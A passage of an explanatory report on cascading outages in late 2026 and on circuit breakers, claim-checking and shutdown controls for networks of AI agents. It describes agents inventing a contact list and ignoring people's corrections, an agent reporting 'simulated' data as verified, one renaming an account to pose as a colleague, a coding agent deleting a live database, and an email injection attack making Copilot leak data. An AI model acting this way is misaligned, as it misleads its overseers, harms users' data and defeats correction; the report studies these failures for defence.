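Microsoft's outage was the clearest cascade. The company's final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes the 12 November outage to a hidden defect, introduced by a July update, in the gateway servers that connect users to their email. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the update on weaker machines, where the defect was less likely to show. On the day of the outage, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service,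 so each remaining server had to handle about 16% more traffic. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, had also moved to the same gateway hours earlier. At the busiest time of the American day, requests built up until servers stopped responding.

When a Microsoft server stopped responding, its traffic moved to servers that were still working, but they had the same defect and failed too. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, which would leave the rest with at least five times their usual share of traffic. Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. The gaps Microsoft had left between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem made them ineffective, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly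 reverse a months-old one, so engineers had to write a new update. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours and affected several services, including the AI assistant Copilot.

The FAA's failure began the next day with a new router in Arkansas. Funk (2026), in *FAA leader to face Congress*, reports that the router sent out thousands of connection attempts and overloaded older parts of the network. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights had intermittent problems with radar and communications. The problems affected both primary and backup lines, so the backup was not independent. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It added that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The FAA stopped departures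 nationwide for more than four hours.

The other organisations gave less detail about their outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug on 16 November and Apple blamed an internal update on 17 November. The NSA lost an internal network on 17 November during what it called routine maintenance. The Trump administration said there was no indication that the outages were linked.

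On these accounts, the outages did not cascade from one organisation to the next. The July defect and the incompatible routers would have existed even with no connection between Microsoft and the FAA. A common cause is harder to rule out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after engineers patched flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had recently helped to find flaws in PHP. But Matishak (2026) wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's patching.

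*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Clayton also attributed the outages as a whole to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws in the preceding months, and hurried fixes leave less time for testing. Hurried patching could raise the rate of failures everywhere, but it doesn't explain why these failures came in the same week. It is also a poor explanation for some of them, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA was installing new equipment. The present evidence best supports a coincidence of separate failures, though hurried patching may have contributed to the NSA's.

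Coincidences like this are not very surprising. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of problems. Downdetector received nearly 6 million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. Three outages scattered at random over 30 days would all fall within seven days of each other about 14% of the time. Even with only three outages every 30 days, such a cluster would appear by chance in most years.

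| Case | First fault | What carried it | What made it worse | What ended it | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Query returning duplicates | Shared file, then dependent services | Retried logins | Earlier version of the file | Bot detector used the file |
| Waymo | Power cut | Shared queue for answers | Cars blocking streets | Pause in service | Driving software made the requests |
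| OpenAI | Costly monitoring requests | Failed address lookups | Engineers locked out | Less load, more capacity, removal of the new service | AI services went down |
| Microsoft | Defect in an update | Redirected traffic | Waiting traffic hitting restarted servers | New update | Copilot went down |
| November outages as a group | Separate faults | No known link | Not applicable | Separate repairs | Possibly more patching |

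### Errors passed from one agent to another

In these incidents, the damage spread through files, requests and redirected traffic. None involved an AI agent believing another agent's false statement, the kind of failure the experiments measured. Documenting such a case in real use would require records of the first agent's error, the second agent's reliance on it and the harm that followed. No well-sourced public case appears to meet that standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the evidence for multi-agent failures in deployed systems as limited.

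The nearest example is an engineer's own account, *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other*. It describes a "cascading hallucination" in a client's workflow, which moved product data from a business database to an online shop. About 30% of the records had no entry in one of the product category fields. The account is plausible, but nobody has corroborated it. In another story, two agents kept responding to each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls the incident documented, but the sourcing is weak. Even if the story is true, it describes a loop that nobody stopped, which need not involve a false claim.

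The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Few companies had deliberately connected several agents by mid-2026, as Reid and colleagues found, so there have been few opportunities for them to occur. When an error does spread, it may also be hard to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs with full records, many from research systems. The first symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. Commonly, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and an agent then acted on it. The system delivered a wrong answer in 72 of the runs and stalled or otherwise failed to answer in the other 23. A company that received one of those wrong answers would have no crash to investigate, and might blame the last agent or the original data.

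In 26 of the runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, which makes it even harder to assign blame. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists tracing failures across agents as an open research problem.

Public databases of AI incidents are also poorly suited to finding these cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) narrowed 3,754 records from two large databases to 695 incidents involving agents. It included only failures between agents and people, so an error that passed between two agents inside a company could easily be left out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds that general databases do not consistently record how an agent failure came about, such as which tools and permissions the agent had. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations. It counts a coding agent's reported deletion of a live database in July 2025 as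 real harm. It counts an attack in which a crafted email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

### How often cascades happen

Even the best incident reports cannot show how common cascades are, because companies write them after large, visible failures and seldom publish anything about faults that stayed within one server or agent.

Suppose that companies publish a report only when one fault leads to at least ten failures in total, counting the first. In the branching model from the theory of cascades, if each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, about 1.4% of faults reach that size, so ten published reports would imply more than 700 faults. If the average is 0.9, nearly 19% reach it, and the same ten reports would imply only about 54 faults. A reader of all ten reports could not tell whether faults were common and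 usually contained, or much rarer and much more likely to spread.

A few of the companies hint at the missing figures. L3Harris says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, and Waymo's count of 7,000 dark signals shows that its cars often got through. But the companies chose these numbers themselves, and Waymo did not say how many crossings went badly.

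The explanations can also change. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but its final report, five days later, attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. A report written after an outage can also make the path to failure look more obvious than it was to the people making decisions at the time. OpenAI's engineers had checked how much processing power and memory their new service would use in every cluster, but not the load on the control plane, which seemed an obvious thing to test only after the outage.

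## Circuit breakers: designs, tests and limits

A fault can spread only while the links it travels along stay open, so an obvious defence is to close them automatically. A circuit breaker is a rule that cuts or slows a link, or halts activity, when a danger signal crosses a threshold. Proposals for AI agents borrow mainly from two older designs, one in software and one in financial markets. (Researchers also use the name for an unrelated method of training a language model to interrupt its own harmful outputs.)

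### Breakers in software and markets

A software breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. Normally it lets calls pass and counts the failures. After a set number of failures, it blocks further calls, which fail immediately without reaching the service. After a waiting period, it lets a trial call through. If the trial succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the breaker blocks calls for another period.

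A tripped circuit breaker spares the failing service from retries and stops the calling program from using up its own capacity while it waits. But the breaker has to detect failures before that capacity runs out. Suppose a program makes 20 calls a second, can keep 150 open at once, and gives up on a call after 10 seconds. If the service hangs, the program reaches its limit after 7.5 seconds, before any call has counted as a failure. If the program gives up after 2 seconds instead, only about 40 calls are open at once, and a breaker set to trip at five failures does so about 2.2 seconds after the service hangs.

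Financial exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A halt gives traders time to find out whether the fall is justified and buyers time to return.

The best-known evidence for halts comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Reid and colleagues note temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off American shares. Automated trading contributed to the crash. The exchange's software paused trading in a widely traded stock-index future for five seconds as its price plunged. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The timing makes it plausible that the pause caused the recovery, but one episode can't prove it. The pause also covered only one market, and some individual shares kept falling and traded for as little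 as a cent in the minutes that followed.

China's circuit breaker may have made a market fall worse. In January 2016 the country introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index fell 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It did so again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator withdrew the rule that evening. Critics argued that the halts had sped up the selling, because traders rushed to sell as a limit approached so that they wouldn't be locked in. Chinese shares were under pressure for other reasons too, so it is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused. But the limits were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for prices to settle after the first halt.

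### Proposals for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes market-style circuit breakers for large networks of AI agents. The agents would trade services in a controlled online economy, partly sealed off from the open internet. Automatic monitors would check for danger signals such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

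The system would respond in steps. It might first raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can act, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would also trigger an investigation, and full operation would resume only after the investigators had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This is stricter than a software breaker, which restarts as soon as a trial call succeeds. Tomašev and colleagues also want to divide the economy into sections with monitored gateways between them, similar to the sectors that keep air traffic control loosely coupled. These divisions would limit the spread of a fault even if no alarm went off.

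A second proposal comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks. Its list for AI agents includes cascading failures as entry ASI08. Henderson and Nagpal, in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an early public draft of the entry, describe a single error passing from agent to agent until it causes system-wide harm. The error may be something a model made up, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a compromised memory. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells such safeguards, recommends isolation, short-lived access rights, and circuit breakers between the agent that plans a task and the agent that carries it out.

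Some evidence supports putting a breaker there. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. But neither OWASP's draft nor the DeepMind proposal reports a test of a breaker.

### Who can stop the agents

Someone must also have the power to use a breaker. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers by who governs them.

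If one organisation runs every agent in a system, it can stop them all, but shutting down a supervising agent doesn't automatically shut down the agents it launched. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to those agents and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

In the next tier, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under agreed rules. Each organisation can stop only its own agents, but the marketplace can slow or pause all of them. Reid and colleagues suggest breakers that act in steps, as at DeepMind, and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. They also recommend hiding exactly what triggers limits on shared resources, so that agents can't exploit the triggers. Secrecy might have reduced the rush to sell in China, but it also makes halts harder for honest participants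 to plan for.

On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents. A company can cap its own agents' spending, rate of action and use of tools, but according to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can halt a cascade that spreads through shared infrastructure. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business to stop a cascade.

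Suppose ten companies run equal numbers of agents, which exchange messages at random, and the branching number is 1.2, meaning that each wrong output leads to 1.2 more on average. If one company stops all its agents, the branching number falls to 1.08, and the error can still spread widely. If two companies do so, it falls to 0.96, and the cascade will die out. A company that acts alone protects itself, but stopping the cascade may require an agreement between companies, and they have not yet made one.

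### Checking each claim

Most of the proposed triggers measure how much agents are doing or how fast. They could catch a runaway loop or a surge of requests like Waymo's, but a false but fluent message can spread without raising either measure. The outdated notice that reached nearly every agent in the experiments spread through the team's ordinary messages. To stop it, a breaker would have to check what the messages claimed.

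Xie and colleagues built and tested software that intercepts and checks each message between agents. It uses a language model to split the message into separate claims, then compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It accepts claims that follow from the record and rejects those that contradict it. It can also look up uncertain claims in a knowledge base. If it finds any claim false, it withholds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.

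The software has three settings for handling uncertain claims. The light setting flags them and lets them through. The balanced setting looks up only those from influential agents, such as a hub, and the strict setting looks up all of them. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in teams built with three frameworks and compared the settings with three other safeguards. In self-review, each agent rereads its own work before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard checks whether work is moving between agents along permitted routes.

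| Safeguard | Final result free of the planted claim | Task safely finished | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim checks, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

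AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the false claim out of the final result, but they usually left the team without a usable result. A safeguard that stops all work would score 100% in the first column, so the second column is a better measure of success.

Self-review has a low token count (a token is a word or part of a word), but the counts cover only the runs that ended safely. If failed runs use as many tokens as safe ones, each safe result takes about 40,000 tokens with self-review, 24,000 with light claim checks and 62,000 with strict ones. On that assumption, the light setting uses the fewest tokens per safe result of the six. Moving from the balanced to the strict setting nearly doubles the tokens per safe result and yields two more safe results in every hundred runs.

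Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version to see which ones mattered. When the software still checked claims but no longer blocked messages or sent them back, only 3% of final results were clean, compared with 2% for teams with no protection. Those runs used nearly five times as many tokens as unprotected ones.

Results varied widely around the averages. Self-review kept between 73% and 100% of results clean when the planted claim was undisguised, but at most 19% when it was disguised. For one kind of disguised claim in LangGraph, the light setting kept only 58% of results clean.

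The test also gave the software a good chance of succeeding, because Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves. A company's agents will often make claims about new events or private data that no reference covers. When the software can't settle a claim, it passes the claim on with a warning, which an agent may ignore. The comparison covers only runs with a planted claim, so it doesn't show how often the software would delay ordinary work by rejecting true statements.

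A false belief can also spread through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. Checks on messages alone would have missed the file. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

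### From a warning to a correction

The AI Village agents had been told the truth and carried on anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that this is common in runs that fail. In 68 of its 95 failed runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued in 19. In one of these runs, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

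An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%), but no response in any run removed the error. The team usually changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that checks without blocking achieve very little.

The study makes self-correction look rarer than it is, because it includes only failed runs. A team of agents that fixed its error would usually have succeeded and been left out. In some of the failed runs, the agents fixed one error before another caused the failure. Claude, an AI model, made all the annotations, and the study has no human annotations of the same kind to compare them with. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake.

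Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, is the usual remedy once an error has spread. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. A rule that ends stalled runs, the control most like an ordinary circuit breaker, could have helped in 40% of runs, and an independent judge that read the neglected evidence in 74%. These are estimates from transcripts, and nobody has rerun the teams with the controls in place.

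### The cost of a halt and the limits of rollback

Even a halt that works does some harm. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that power, water and health services have to run continuously, so their operators can't simply switch a system off while they investigate.

Checks also raise false alarms, which can outnumber real catches because serious errors are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 carries a harmful error, and a check catches 95% of those but also blocks 2% of sound messages. It will block about 21 sound messages for every harmful one it stops. If each alarm goes to a person, the staff may face a queue like Waymo's.

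The usual reply is to make the response proportionate, for example by slowing an agent before stopping it, or by isolating one section and leaving the rest running. A system can also reserve resource-intensive checks for the agents whose errors spread furthest, as Xie and colleagues' balanced setting does. That setting produced nearly as many safe results as the strict one, so selective checking need not reduce protection much.

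Actions outside the system are harder to deal with, because a halt comes too late to prevent them and rollback doesn't undo them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some software. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then waited for 81 turns. A breaker could have ended the wait sooner, and rollback could have erased the agent's belief that it had asked the right person, but neither would have restored the account's name.

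Rollback can repeat an action. If a conventional program sends a payment request twice, it can attach the same identifier to both so that the bank ignores the duplicate. An agent restored to an earlier state writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old one, so the agent may pay twice.

It is best to intervene before an action takes effect. Reid and colleagues recommend human approval for large or irreversible commitments and a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. Thapa and colleagues also favour human approval, along with narrow permissions, isolation and a way to roll back actions. These measures give up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, but only for the actions that would be hardest to put right.

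### When the breaker is the problem

A breaker is one more part that can fail, and Perrow warned that added safety devices make a system more complex. Even a breaker that works as designed can make a cascade worse, because removing a busy agent may overload the others just as a crash would. A breaker should therefore reduce incoming work as well as cut off the faulty part.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the breaker can't reach a result. Blocking everything means that a fault in the breaker stops the whole system, while letting everything through removes the protection when it may be most needed. As a compromise, Xie and colleagues' software allows a fixed number of rewrites, then drops claims it has found to be false and forwards those it still can't confirm or refute, marked as high-risk. The limit prevents an endless loop of corrections, but a claim that is hard to check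 can still get through. Cloudflare's outage suggests that some systems could instead keep using the last version known to work.

It is harder to decide how complex the breaker should be. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that a control system must become more complex to handle a wider range of situations, which also makes it harder to predict. He expects companies to let AI agents repair failures on their own, and he expects the agents to eventually make a failure worse. Engineers will then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did, perhaps while the agents keep interfering. His prediction is about repair agents, but the same concern applies to a breaker that relies on a language model. A simple limit on spending or message rates is easy to understand but will miss most false statements. A language model can catch more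 of them but may share the blind spots of the agents it checks.

A circuit breaker that uses a model can work alongside a simple limit if the limit doesn't depend on the model. The model can check individual claims, while a fixed cap on activity or spending stops the agents when they exceed it, regardless of the model's output. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system before deployment by feeding it corrupted outputs, delayed replies and contradictory tool results. Those tests should include runs in which the breaker is slow, wrong or switched off.
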